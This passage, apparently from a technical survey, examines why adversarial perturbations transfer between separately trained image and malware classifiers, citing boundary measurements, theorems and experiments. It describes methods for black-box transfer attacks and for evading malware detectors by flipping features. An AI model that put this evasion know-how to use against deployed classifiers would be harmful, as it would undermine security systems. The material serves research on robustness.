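- adversarial, meaning towards an adversarial example computed on f₁;
- random, meaning towards a uniformly random input that f₁ puts in a different class from x.

The researchers trained a logistic regression model, an SVM and a fully connected neural network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, on MNIST and on a reduced version of the DREBIN malware data. They searched along each line in steps of 0.05 and averaged the ℓ₂ distances over the test set.

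Boundaries were closest to the input in adversarial directions and farthest from it in random ones. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the boundary in adversarial directions, random directions and the direction of another class. On MNIST, for example, the logistic regression model's boundary lay about 4 units from a digit in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries lay within 1 unit of that boundary. The malware models showed the same pattern, although the search for their boundaries passed through fractional feature values that no real app can have.

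The SVM was an exception. The gaps to the other models were much larger along adversarial directions computed on it. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because their SVM combined a separate two-way classifier for each class, which changes the problem the attack has to solve.

The measure also doesn't capture what a model's answer changes to, only where it first changes, so two models with a gap of zero may still give different wrong answers. This matters for targeted attacks but not for untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong answer.

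### Overshooting the surrogate's boundary

These distances show how large a perturbation an attacker needs to cross both boundaries. For an undefended fully connected network on MNIST, the average distance to the boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64.

| Victim | Distance to surrogate's boundary | Average gap to victim's boundary | Sum | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1.64 | 0.32 | 1.96 | 5 |
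| Adversarially trained network | 1.64 | 0.63 | 2.27 | 5 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the gap, but the budget was still more than twice what an average image required. The sum overstates the budget needed, because the gap is an absolute value and the victim's boundary is sometimes closer than the surrogate's. With a budget of 2, however, the attack would barely reach the average undefended victim's boundary and might well fall short of the defended one's.

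Another attack in the same study avoids the overshoot by looking for a perturbation inside the region where the surrogate is exactly linear. It can find smaller perturbations than a gradient step does, but only 17% of its examples transferred, compared with 95% for a gradient step that used the whole budget.

Newer measurements suggest that adversarial training moves a model's boundary farther from the data, whereas Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it leaves the boundary roughly where it was. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the closest boundary point around each test image. On MNIST, perturbations of length 2 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 2%, while an adversarially trained network kept 69%. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of length 0.5 reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to zero, while the adversarially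 trained version kept 65%. The earlier finding probably reflects the weaker training methods of 2017. The overshoot argument still holds for MNIST, however, because perturbations of length 4 reduced the newer adversarially trained network's accuracy to under 1%.

### How many directions two models share

If only one narrow direction fooled both models, a slight difference between them could stop the attack from transferring. Tramèr and colleagues therefore counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool the surrogate, then tested each one on the victim.

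The count comes from a lemma about perturbations of length 1 that each achieve at least a fraction α of the gain from moving the same distance along the surrogate's input gradient. At most 1/α² of them, rounded down, can be perpendicular to one another, and a set of that size always exists if the input has enough dimensions.

The upper limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared components of g along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than ‖g‖². Each component must be at least α‖g‖, so k directions require kα² ≤ 1. We can reach this limit by rotating k perpendicular axes until g makes the same angle with all of them. The component along each axis is then ‖g‖/√k, which is at least α‖g‖ whenever k ≤ 1/α².

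Now suppose that the loss must rise by γ before the surrogate's answer changes. With a budget of ε, the required share is α = γ/(ε‖g‖), so the number of directions is

k = (ε‖g‖/γ)², rounded down

The paper's main text prints the fraction for α upside down. An attacker whose budget could raise the loss by twice the necessary amount has 4 perpendicular directions to choose from, and one whose budget could raise it by ten times the necessary amount has 100. Doubling the budget quadruples the count, as long as the loss is roughly linear. A large number of adversarial directions therefore partly reflects a large budget.

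The MNIST experiments again used an ℓ₂ budget of 5. One pair of networks was fully connected, and the other was convolutional, meaning that the networks slide small filters across the image. The last two columns give the success of random perturbations drawn from the space that the directions span.

| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim | Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | Random mixtures that fool the victim |
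|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

For the fully connected pair, more than half of the directions transferred. Two 44-dimensional subspaces placed at random in a 784-dimensional space would share only the zero perturbation, so the two networks must have learned related directions.

Far fewer directions transferred between the two convolutional models, about one in seven. Mixtures of directions did far better than single ones, probably because each of the 15 directions has a cosine of only about 0.26 with the gradient, while a mixture with positive weights aligns with it more closely. An attacker who follows the gradient can therefore succeed even when most of the alternative directions fail.

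On DREBIN, the researchers divided the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten. When they flipped one group at a time, an average of 42 groups fooled the surrogate, and 22 of these also fooled the victim. Flipping ten random features caused no more errors than usual. The researchers did not check whether every altered app would still work.

Paiton and colleagues found a flaw in the count for digits. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the original method clipped each perturbed image after constructing the perpendicular directions. Clipping changes a perturbation's direction. When they repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped perturbations was exactly perpendicular. The figures of 44 and 25 therefore count distinct successful perturbations but don't reliably measure the dimension of a space.

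Their own method enforces the pixel limits and the right angles together. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, it found 50 perpendicular adversarial directions, the number at which the researchers stopped the search. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. With perturbations of length 0.25, an ordinary network's accuracy was 2% along the closest direction and only 10% along the tenth. On MNIST, the method found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, probably because most digit pixels are already close to 0 or 1. These measurements support the idea that adversarial examples fill large regions around an image, but they cover one network at a time, so they don't provide a corrected figure for how much of these regions two networks share.

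The similarity between separately trained models' decision boundaries can vary widely. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that two networks have identical best attack directions if their internal representations of the features differ only by a rotation or reflection. In its experiments, how closely networks trained from different random starting points met this condition depended on how the features in the data were correlated. Attack transfer averaged 98% with the most regular correlations, 33% when features were correlated in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated.

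### Agreement across seeds, architectures and widths

A plane shows more of a decision boundary than a line does. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues drew planes through sets of three CIFAR-10 images and recorded the class each model assigned to 2,500 points on each plane. Their reproducibility score is the share of points to which two models assign the same class, averaged over 500 planes.

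The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* compares this score with agreement on actual test images. The networks in each row share an architecture but use different random seeds, which set their starting weights.

| Architecture | Test images | Test images after random edits | Planes through three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| ResNet-18 | 96% | 84% | 84% |
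| Vision transformer | 87% | 78% | 75% |
| MLP-Mixer | 83% | 70% | 67% |

The edits included crops, rotations, blur and colour changes. For ResNet-18, disagreement was 4% on test images and 16% on the planes, so agreement on test images exaggerates how similar two networks are in the space between those images.

Convolutional networks of different designs had similar decision regions. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn which patches to relate, had noticeably different ones, as did fully connected networks and MLP-Mixers. Some of the disagreement between the small vision transformer and the convolutional ResNet-18 comes from the transformer's errors, since it was only about 75% accurate, compared with about 95% for the ResNet-18.

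Even when two networks share an architecture and training data, how closely their decision regions match depends on their width. Somepalli and colleagues varied the number of filters in a ResNet-18 and gave 20% of the training images wrong labels. Very narrow and very wide networks produced consistent regions from one seed to the next. At intermediate widths, around the point where a network can only just fit all its training labels, the regions broke into many small fragments and agreement between seeds fell sharply. Agreement also fell with correct labels, but less. Networks of intermediate width also had the highest test error when some labels were wrong, which fits the idea that models that generalise well resemble each other more closely.

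For larger networks, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers whose accuracy lay between 79% and 83%, which removes most of the accuracy problem. They attacked each model with 50 steps of PGD at a max-norm budget of 8/255 and tested the results on the others, using only images that both models had classified correctly. Their similarity score is the logarithm of the percentage fooled, averaged over both directions of attack. Converted back into approximate percentages, the scores are:

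| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-S) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 69% | 67% |
| Optimiser settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |

Across all pairs of the 69 architectures, attacks transferred about 15% of the time. White-box PGD succeeds against ordinary networks almost every time at this budget, so these percentages are close to the ratio of black-box to white-box success. Attacks built on a surrogate that differed from the victim only in its seed thus reached about two thirds of the white-box success rate, while those built on a different architecture typically reached less than a sixth. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where perturbations learned against one ResNet-18 transferred much better to other ResNet-18s than to vision transformers.

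Hwang and colleagues use transfer to measure how similar two boundaries are, so their figures can't serve as independent evidence that similar boundaries cause transfer. They chose this measure for practical reasons. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form more than 160 million combinations of three, far too many for Somepalli's planes to cover, and the line search of Tramèr and colleagues often failed to converge on ImageNet models. As a result, the independent boundary measurements come mostly from small images, while the evidence on large networks comes mostly from transfer itself.

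### Near the data and away from it

Natural images occupy only a thin region of the space of possible images. Researchers call this region the data manifold. Most images outside it look like static. An adversarial example can be extremely close to a photograph and still lie off the manifold, because the perturbation changes the image in a way that photographs do not vary.

Two models can agree everywhere on the data manifold and still share no adversarial weakness. Suppose that inputs have two coordinates, u and v, and that v is 0 in all real data. One model scores an input as u + 10v, the other scores it as u − 10v, and each outputs "yes" if its score is positive. On real data both scores equal u, so the models always agree, and their boundaries cross the line of real data at the same point. Starting from u = 1 on that line, an attacker can reach the first model's boundary with a perturbation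 of length about 0.1, almost all of it a reduction in v. The same perturbation raises the second model's score from 1 to about 1.98, which moves the input away from that model's boundary. Training on more data with v = 0 would not make the models more alike.

Real networks may not behave like this, but measurements between real images cannot rule it out. Planes through three photographs contain hardly any of the directions that attacks use. The sampling is also too coarse to show boundaries close to an image. Two random CIFAR-10 images are very roughly 20 units apart, so if the 2,500 points form a 50-by-50 grid, neighbouring points are about half a unit apart, whereas the nearest boundary of the ordinary ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues tested was typically only about 0.1 units from the image. They also found that boundaries are less curved between two test images, where the planes cross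 them, than between an image and an adversarial example.

Far from the data, networks clearly disagree. Somepalli and colleagues made images from uniformly random pixels and found that each network gave nearly all of them the same one or two labels. A DenseNet, a convolutional design, called them birds, while a vision transformer called them frogs or cars. The paper explains the uniformity with a lemma. Suppose that a network's score lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L/√n per unit of distance, where n is the number of pixel values. On a random image, the score then lies within t of its median with a probability of at least

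1 − L · exp(−πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) with L = 5 and t = 0.1, this is over 99%. But a network whose score falls from near-certainty to below one half within a distance of 0.1 needs an L of more than 200, and the lemma guarantees nothing for an L that large. The experiment supports the uniform answers better than the theory does. Even when the lemma's guarantee holds, it doesn't explain why two networks would give the same answer.

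*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes why training does not constrain networks in this region. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the whole network is a patchwork of linear pieces. Training data determine where the pieces meet. Beyond the data, the outermost pieces continue, and a small difference in slope between two networks produces a gap in their outputs that grows with distance. Attacks limited to small perturbations do not move the input far enough for this gap to matter much. For them, the greater risk is a steep slope in a direction that the data leave unconstrained, as in the two-coordinate example.

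Tramèr and colleagues, however, measured along adversarial and random directions, which both lead off the manifold, and still found mostly small gaps between boundaries. Boundaries can therefore be close even away from the data, at least for simple digit classifiers and up to the point where the predicted class first changes.

Experiments with distilled surrogates suggest that the agreement weakens with distance from the starting point. In distillation, a student network learns from a teacher's outputs, with or without the true labels. Somepalli and colleagues found that this brought the student's decision regions closer to the teacher's in almost every combination they tried. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) used distilled students as surrogates, which did well with single-step attacks but lost their advantage with multi-step PGD. In the plots, the student's boundary matched its teachers' near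 the starting point but missed large regions farther out, which may be why PGD transferred less well.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, build an attack on the premise that models' decision boundaries align near natural images and diverge away from them. They test whether staying closer to natural images helps, but they do not measure the boundaries. Their simplest version resizes the image before each gradient computation to suppress the parts of the perturbation that natural images would not contain. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 0.03, this raised the average success rate on twelve ImageNet victim models from 15.2% to 20.2%, and adding a learned starting point raised it to 28.6%. The gain fits the premise, but resizing also smooths the perturbation and keeps the attack from fitting the surrogate's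 exact pixel grid. Either effect could improve transfer even if the perturbed image stayed just as far from natural images.

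## What low error guarantees about shared perturbations

Two accurate models must agree on most real inputs, but it is less clear whether some perturbation must fool them both. Measurements of decision boundaries can't settle this, because they cover only the networks that researchers have trained. Several theorems instead assume that both models have low error and show, under certain further assumptions, that such a perturbation exists. An attacker who has only a surrogate may still not find it.

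### From low error to agreement

Write f and h for two classifiers and y for the true label. Whenever f and h give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than their error rates allow:

P(f(x) ≠ h(x)) ≤ P(f(x) ≠ y) + P(h(x) ≠ y)

If two models each have an error of at most δ/2, they disagree on at most a fraction δ of the data, so two models with 2% error each disagree on at most 4%. Actual disagreement is often lower, because models tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. The ResNet-18s that Somepalli and colleagues compared were about 95% accurate, so they could have disagreed on up to about 10% of test images, but they disagreed on only 4%.

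The bound covers only inputs from the data distribution, and adversarial examples need not come from it.

Low error does guarantee one kind of shared perturbation. If two models correctly classify a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, adding the difference between the images to the cat photograph turns it into the dog photograph and changes both models' answers. But for CIFAR-10 photographs, this change is roughly 200 times larger than the smallest perturbation that fools an ordinary network, so a useful theorem has to show that a much smaller shared perturbation exists.

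### A theorem for data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove such a result for images that come from a generator. This is a function g that turns a list z of d random numbers into an image, where each number follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The generator must be smooth, so that similar lists give similar images:

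‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂)

Here ω is an increasing function. In the simplest case, ω(t) = Lt, so the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a region of any shape in the space of lists holds half of the probability, then enlarging it to include every point within a distance t raises its probability to at least Φ(t), the chance that a standard Gaussian number is below t. For t = 2, that is 97.7%. A distance of 2 is short compared with the typical length of a list, which is about √d. It is a fifth of that length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

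To apply this to a classifier, take one class and look at the region that the classifier assigns to all the others. If no class has more than half of the data, this region holds at least half of the probability. Enlarging it by t covers nearly everything, so most inputs in the class lie close to an input that gets a different answer. Adding up the classes gives Theorem 1. For any classifier, a perturbation no larger than ω(t) changes the answer on at least this share of inputs:

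1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2)

At t = 2 the share is 83%. The formula is a simplification, and the exact version gives 95% for two equal classes.

Theorem 3 extends the argument to two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the generated data. A single perturbation no larger than ω(t) changes both classifiers' answers on at least this share of inputs:

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2) − 2δ

The proof enlarges the region that neither classifier assigns to a given class, then discards the inputs on which the two disagree. Each discarded input may count under two classes, so the formula subtracts 2δ, where δ is the probability that the classifiers disagree. If each classifier has 2% error, δ is at most 0.04 and the formula subtracts at most 0.08.

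| Distance t between lists | Inputs with a perturbation that fools one classifier | Inputs with a perturbation that fools two classifiers, 2% error each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 24% | at least 16% |
| 2 | at least 83% | at least 75% |
| 3 | at least 99% | at least 91% |

However large the perturbation, the guarantee for the two classifiers never exceeds 92%. For two models with 25% error each, it disappears altogether.

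Theorem 3 also requires that each class's share of the data, plus δ, be at most one half. Ten equal classes satisfy this, but two equal classes do so only if the classifiers never disagree. Fawzi and colleagues note that a general version follows in the same way. For two equal classes and t = 2, the general version gives about 91%, which is higher than the 75% in the table because it avoids the simplification.

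### Why an existing perturbation may be of no use

The theorem's perturbations may be too large for a real attack. Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and compared the bound for a single classifier with the perturbations that fooled real networks. The table shows the perturbation size that is enough to fool a classifier on a quarter of images, as a fraction of the average image's norm.

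| Dataset and network | Theorem 1 | Measured, altered image must come from the generator | Measured, any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the theorem allows a perturbation 500 times larger than necessary. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and average about half brightness, a tenth of an image's norm is roughly 13/255 per pixel, above the common budget of 8/255. Most of this gap probably comes from estimating the generator's smoothness. When distances were measured between lists instead of images, the bound was only about three to five times the measured values for these networks.

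The theorem also applies to changed answers, which are not always errors. The generator could have produced the altered image in the proof, and that image may really belong to another class. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the bound on a single classifier applies to human vision too. If small perturbations don't fool people, a very smooth generator with a large d cannot be a good model of natural images.

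The bigger difficulty for attackers is that the proof constructs the perturbation from both classifiers' decision regions, and they know only the surrogate's. The perturbed image also stays within the set of images that the generator can produce, whereas attacks usually leave that set because much smaller perturbations work outside it, as the last column shows.

The two-coordinate models described earlier score an input as u + 10v and u − 10v, and v is 0 in all real data. Suppose that u follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The data then come from a smooth generator with L = 1, and the models never disagree on them. Theorem 3 guarantees a shared perturbation of length at most 2 on at least 83% of inputs, and it is easy to find one by hand by moving u past zero. But the cosine between the two models' gradients is −0.98, so an attacker who follows the first model's gradient never fools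 the second, however large the perturbation.

Real networks can have a milder form of the same problem. In the digit experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, the search confined to the surrogate's linear region found perturbations that fooled the surrogate on 93% of inputs, usually in more than one direction. But for 70% of inputs, none of these perturbations fooled the victim. A plain gradient step usually fooled the victim, so perturbations that fooled both models existed for most inputs.

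### A direction that fools every linear separator

For linear classifiers, the training data alone can determine a shared direction. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, consider all the linear classifiers that separate a two-class training set without error. One of them is an SVM, called hard-margin because it allows no training errors. Standard theory expresses its weights in terms of the training points xᵢ and their labels yᵢ = ±1:

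w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

Now take any other separator, with score w · x + b, and let γ > 0 be the smallest value of yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) over the training points. Because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero, we can add the offset b without changing the total:

w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0

The two weight vectors therefore have a positive cosine, and moving any training point far enough against w* changes the other separator's prediction. An attacker who uses a hard-margin SVM as the surrogate can compute this direction without access to the victim model.

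The cosine between w* and each model may still be small, and then the attack needs a large budget. In the two-coordinate example, w* points along u and its cosine with each model is about 0.1. An attack along u fools both models but needs about ten times the budget of a white-box attack.

Charles and colleagues also prove a version for classifiers trained on two independent samples from the same distribution. It assumes that each classifier is confident on most of its n training points, meaning that it gives them the correct answer with a score of at least 1 in magnitude. Let ρ be the share of points without such a score, B the largest allowed length of the weight vector and R the largest length of an input. With a probability of at least 1 − 4/n², one direction then works against both classifiers on at least this many points from each training set:

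(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

With 100,000 points, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, the formula guarantees about 79% of each set. With 1,000 points and the same ρ and BR, its value is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The direction depends on which points both classifiers get right, so computing it exactly requires the victim's predictions. Like the earlier result, this one does not limit the size of the perturbation.

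### Shifting inputs between the class means

An attacker can also compute a perturbation without training any model. For two equally common classes and a linear classifier without an offset, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove that

average distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ + 2MR

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean inputs of the two classes, M is the largest length of an input, and R is now the error rate. With M = 1 and 2% error, the second term is only 0.04, so if the class means are close together, every accurate linear classifier of this kind is fragile. Class means are often close together in image tasks, where images of the same class vary a great deal.

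Tramèr and colleagues turned the difference of means into an attack. They shift each input by a fixed length ε towards the other class's mean:

r = −ε · y · (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂

The analysis also applies to nonlinear models whose score has the form w · φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into a list of features. In a quadratic model the features include products of pairs of pixels, and in a neural network they are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. Such a model is vulnerable if it meets two conditions. First, w must point roughly along the difference between the classes' mean features, with a cosine Δ between the two that is positive and much larger than the error rate. Second, shifting the pixels along the difference between the classes' mean inputs must also shift the features along the difference between the classes' mean features.

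To make the second condition precise, measure the change in the features in units of half the distance between the mean features. Let a be the movement towards the other class and c the sideways movement. A movement of a = 1 takes a class's average to the midpoint between the two. The condition is then

average a ≥ 1 + (√(1 − Δ²)/Δ) · average |c|

The second term covers the worst case, in which the sideways movement pushes the score back in the correct direction. The paper prints 1 − Δ instead of √(1 − Δ²). The printed value is too small because, by Pythagoras' theorem, a unit vector with a cosine of Δ to one direction can have a cosine of up to √(1 − Δ²) to a perpendicular one.

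*TRS* points out that even when both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the shift fools the model with a probability above zero. The evidence for a substantial effect comes from experiments. Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and shifted the digits by an ℓ₂ distance of 4.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Δ |
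|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

Guessing would be about 50% accurate, so the shift made the linear model and the fully connected network less accurate than chance. The convolutional network had the highest Δ but lost the least accuracy. According to the paper, it was the only model to fail the second condition, because its features did not preserve the direction of the shift well enough.

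The researchers conclude that any accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers would be vulnerable to transferred attacks on this task. That conclusion relies on the condition as printed, which contains an error. For the quadratic model, the factor multiplying the sideways movement should be 1.69, not 0.96. The claim therefore needs rechecking, but the measured accuracies are unaffected.

The attack also requires a large perturbation. A shift of 4 changes each pixel by 0.14 if spread evenly, and it leaves a faint trace of the other digit in some images, although a person can still read the original. White-box attacks on ordinary digit networks can succeed with a shift less than half as large. With all ten digits and a max-norm limit of 0.3, the class-mean attack reduced accuracy to 2% for the linear model but only to 66% for the convolutional network.

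The shift also worked on Android malware data, where the average of the apps is not a valid program. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

### Accurate models that resist each other's attacks

Some tasks offer more than one accurate solution. Fawzi and colleagues give an example with images of 2 × 2 pixels that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The vertical images are also slightly brighter. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels makes no errors, and neither does a quadratic classifier with the score

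(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

which is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones. If brightness shifts each pixel by 0.05 up or down, a uniform change of length 0.1 is enough to fool the linear model. The same change has no effect on the quadratic model, since its score depends only on differences between pixels. The smallest perturbation that fools the quadratic model has a length of about 0.71.

The hypothesis of Tramèr and colleagues concerns two models that are both accurate and both fragile, so this example does not contradict it, but their own counterexample does. They started with linear and quadratic models that distinguished 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy. Gradient attacks of length 4 transferred between these models more than 60% of the time.

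The researchers then set two central pixels to positive or negative values, with opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. This is an XOR pattern, in which neither pixel is informative alone but the pair identifies the digit. A linear model cannot use the pattern, so it still relies on the digit's shape. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product predicts the label perfectly.

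Both models remained easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model, and reversing the sign of the pixels' product fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation transferred to the other model. The attacks change different pixels, so the models' gradients must be almost perpendicular.

A shared perturbation still exists, because the attacker can apply both changes at once. Suppose fooling the linear model takes a perturbation of length 2 and fooling the quadratic model takes one of length 1. If the two perturbations change different pixels, their combination has a length of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, which is only slightly longer than the attack on the linear model. But an attacker with only a linear surrogate has no reason to change the two central pixels.

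### The form of the hypothesis that survives

Low error and fragility are therefore not enough to make attacks transfer. Some perturbation does fool both models when the data come from a smooth generator, or when both models are linear classifiers that separate the same training set. But an attack on the surrogate can find such a perturbation only if the models also rely on similar features and the budget is large enough.

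In the lower bound on transfer in *TRS*, the two models' error rates appear only as a subtracted term, which is 0.04 when each model has 2% error. The only term that links the models is the cosine between their gradients. A later lower bound by Zhang and colleagues also depends on gradient similarity and smoothness.

The upper bound on transfer in *TRS* falls as the models' average losses fall. If two models fit the data well and have smooth losses and dissimilar gradients, few targeted attacks with a small budget can transfer between them.

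Neural networks can also be accurate without sharing so many weaknesses. Wiedeman and Wang (*Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) trained pairs of digit classifiers together, with a penalty on the correlation between their internal features. Accuracy hardly changed, but far fewer attacks transferred. This reduction in transfer shrank as the max-norm budget rose from 0.05 to 0.2, perhaps because the more heavily perturbed images no longer resembled normal data. The penalty requires access to both models during training, so the result does not show that a victim's owner could block attacks from a surrogate that an attacker trains later.

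Without the penalty, one network's features were almost a linear function of the other's, even when the networks' weights were far apart. So ordinary training made these networks much more alike than their low error required.

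## Why training on the same data produces the same weaknesses

Accurate classifiers agree on most real inputs, but adversarial examples mostly lie where there is no data. If separately trained models also agree there, something in the data or the training process must push them towards the same behaviour.

### Two linear models trained on different digits

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates the simplest case with two logistic regression models, trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. The models learn similar weights. A linear model's input gradient points along its weight vector, so models with similar weights have similar adversarial examples.

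The training rule explains the similarity. For labels y = ±1, logistic regression has the loss log(1 + exp(−y w · x)), and each step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of this sum to the weights w:

Σ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ w · xᵢ))

Every training input xᵢ pulls the weights towards itself if its label is +1 and pushes them away if its label is −1. Inputs that the model already classifies confidently have little effect. Two large samples from the same distribution give nearly the same average pull, so the weights of the two models trained on them follow nearly the same path.

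The rule also implies that training never changes the weight on a coordinate that is 0 in every training input, because that coordinate is 0 in the sum too. Gradient descent that starts at zero would therefore give v no weight, so it could not produce the models u + 10v and u − 10v, which agreed on all real data but shared no small perturbation. A large weight on v could only be left over from a random starting point, and a penalty on large weights would shrink it.

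Even linear models share their weaknesses only if training keeps sampling noise small. Suppose that each model's weight vector is a shared part plus independent noise, and that the squared length of the noise is r times that of the shared part. In many dimensions the noise vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, so the cosine between two models is about 1/(1 + r). The weakly regularised SVMs of Demontis and colleagues had a cosine of 0.14, so r is about 6. Their strongly regularised SVMs had a cosine of 0.88, so r is about 0.14.

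### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Neural networks are not linear, so their agreement needs a broader explanation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace it to patterns in the data. For a task with two classes, they define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

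E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays correlated when an attacker changes each input in the worst allowed way:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its worst-case correlation is negative.

An invented example shows how the two kinds differ. Suppose each input has two independent coordinates, u and v. In the positive class u averages 1, and in the negative class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The corresponding averages for v are 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker may change an input by up to 0.2.

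| Coordinate | Accuracy if used alone | Correlation with the label | Worst-case correlation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 84% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| v | 98% | 0.89 | −0.89 |

The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score u + 40v and an accuracy of almost 99%. Lowering v by 0.125 brings an average positive input to the decision boundary, whereas u alone would have to fall by 5. A classifier that ignores v can't be more than 84% accurate, so any model more accurate than that relies on v and is open to much the same attack. Unlike in the case of u + 10v and u − 10v, the data here contain information about v, so they determine the sign of its weight.

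Ordinary training favors features that help predict the label, whether or not they are robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that models trained on independent samples of the same data will therefore learn similar non-robust features, and that a perturbation reversing those features will fool all of them.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples alone:

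1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Pick a target class for each training image and run 100 steps of PGD towards it, with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5.
3. Relabel the perturbed image as the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
5. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. One version used random target classes, while the other always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned the visible shapes from the second version would classify every cat in the test set as a deer and score close to zero.

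| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Test accuracy on ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The perturbations therefore contain information that helps to classify ordinary photographs, even though people cannot see it.

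The results with random targets probably overstate the effect. A random label is initially uncorrelated with an image's visible content, but PGD may push that content slightly towards the target class, and a network can learn from that faint signal. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The version with a fixed target class controls for this leak because the visible content points strongly to the wrong class, and a small perturbation cannot reverse that.

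The new network might also just be copying the old one's features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts this description and says it is what the researchers meant. If the copied features were quirks of the old network, they would not help on unaltered test images.

The researchers then linked these features to transfer. They trained five architectures on the perturbed images with fixed targets and recorded each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained the same architectures normally and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled them. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the perturbed images. This supports the feature account, but the experiment used only five architectures and one source network, so general similarity to a ResNet-50 might explain both results.

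### The same images with a different training objective

Networks may share non-robust features because those features are parts of ordinary objects. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images with random targets, so that it would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network.

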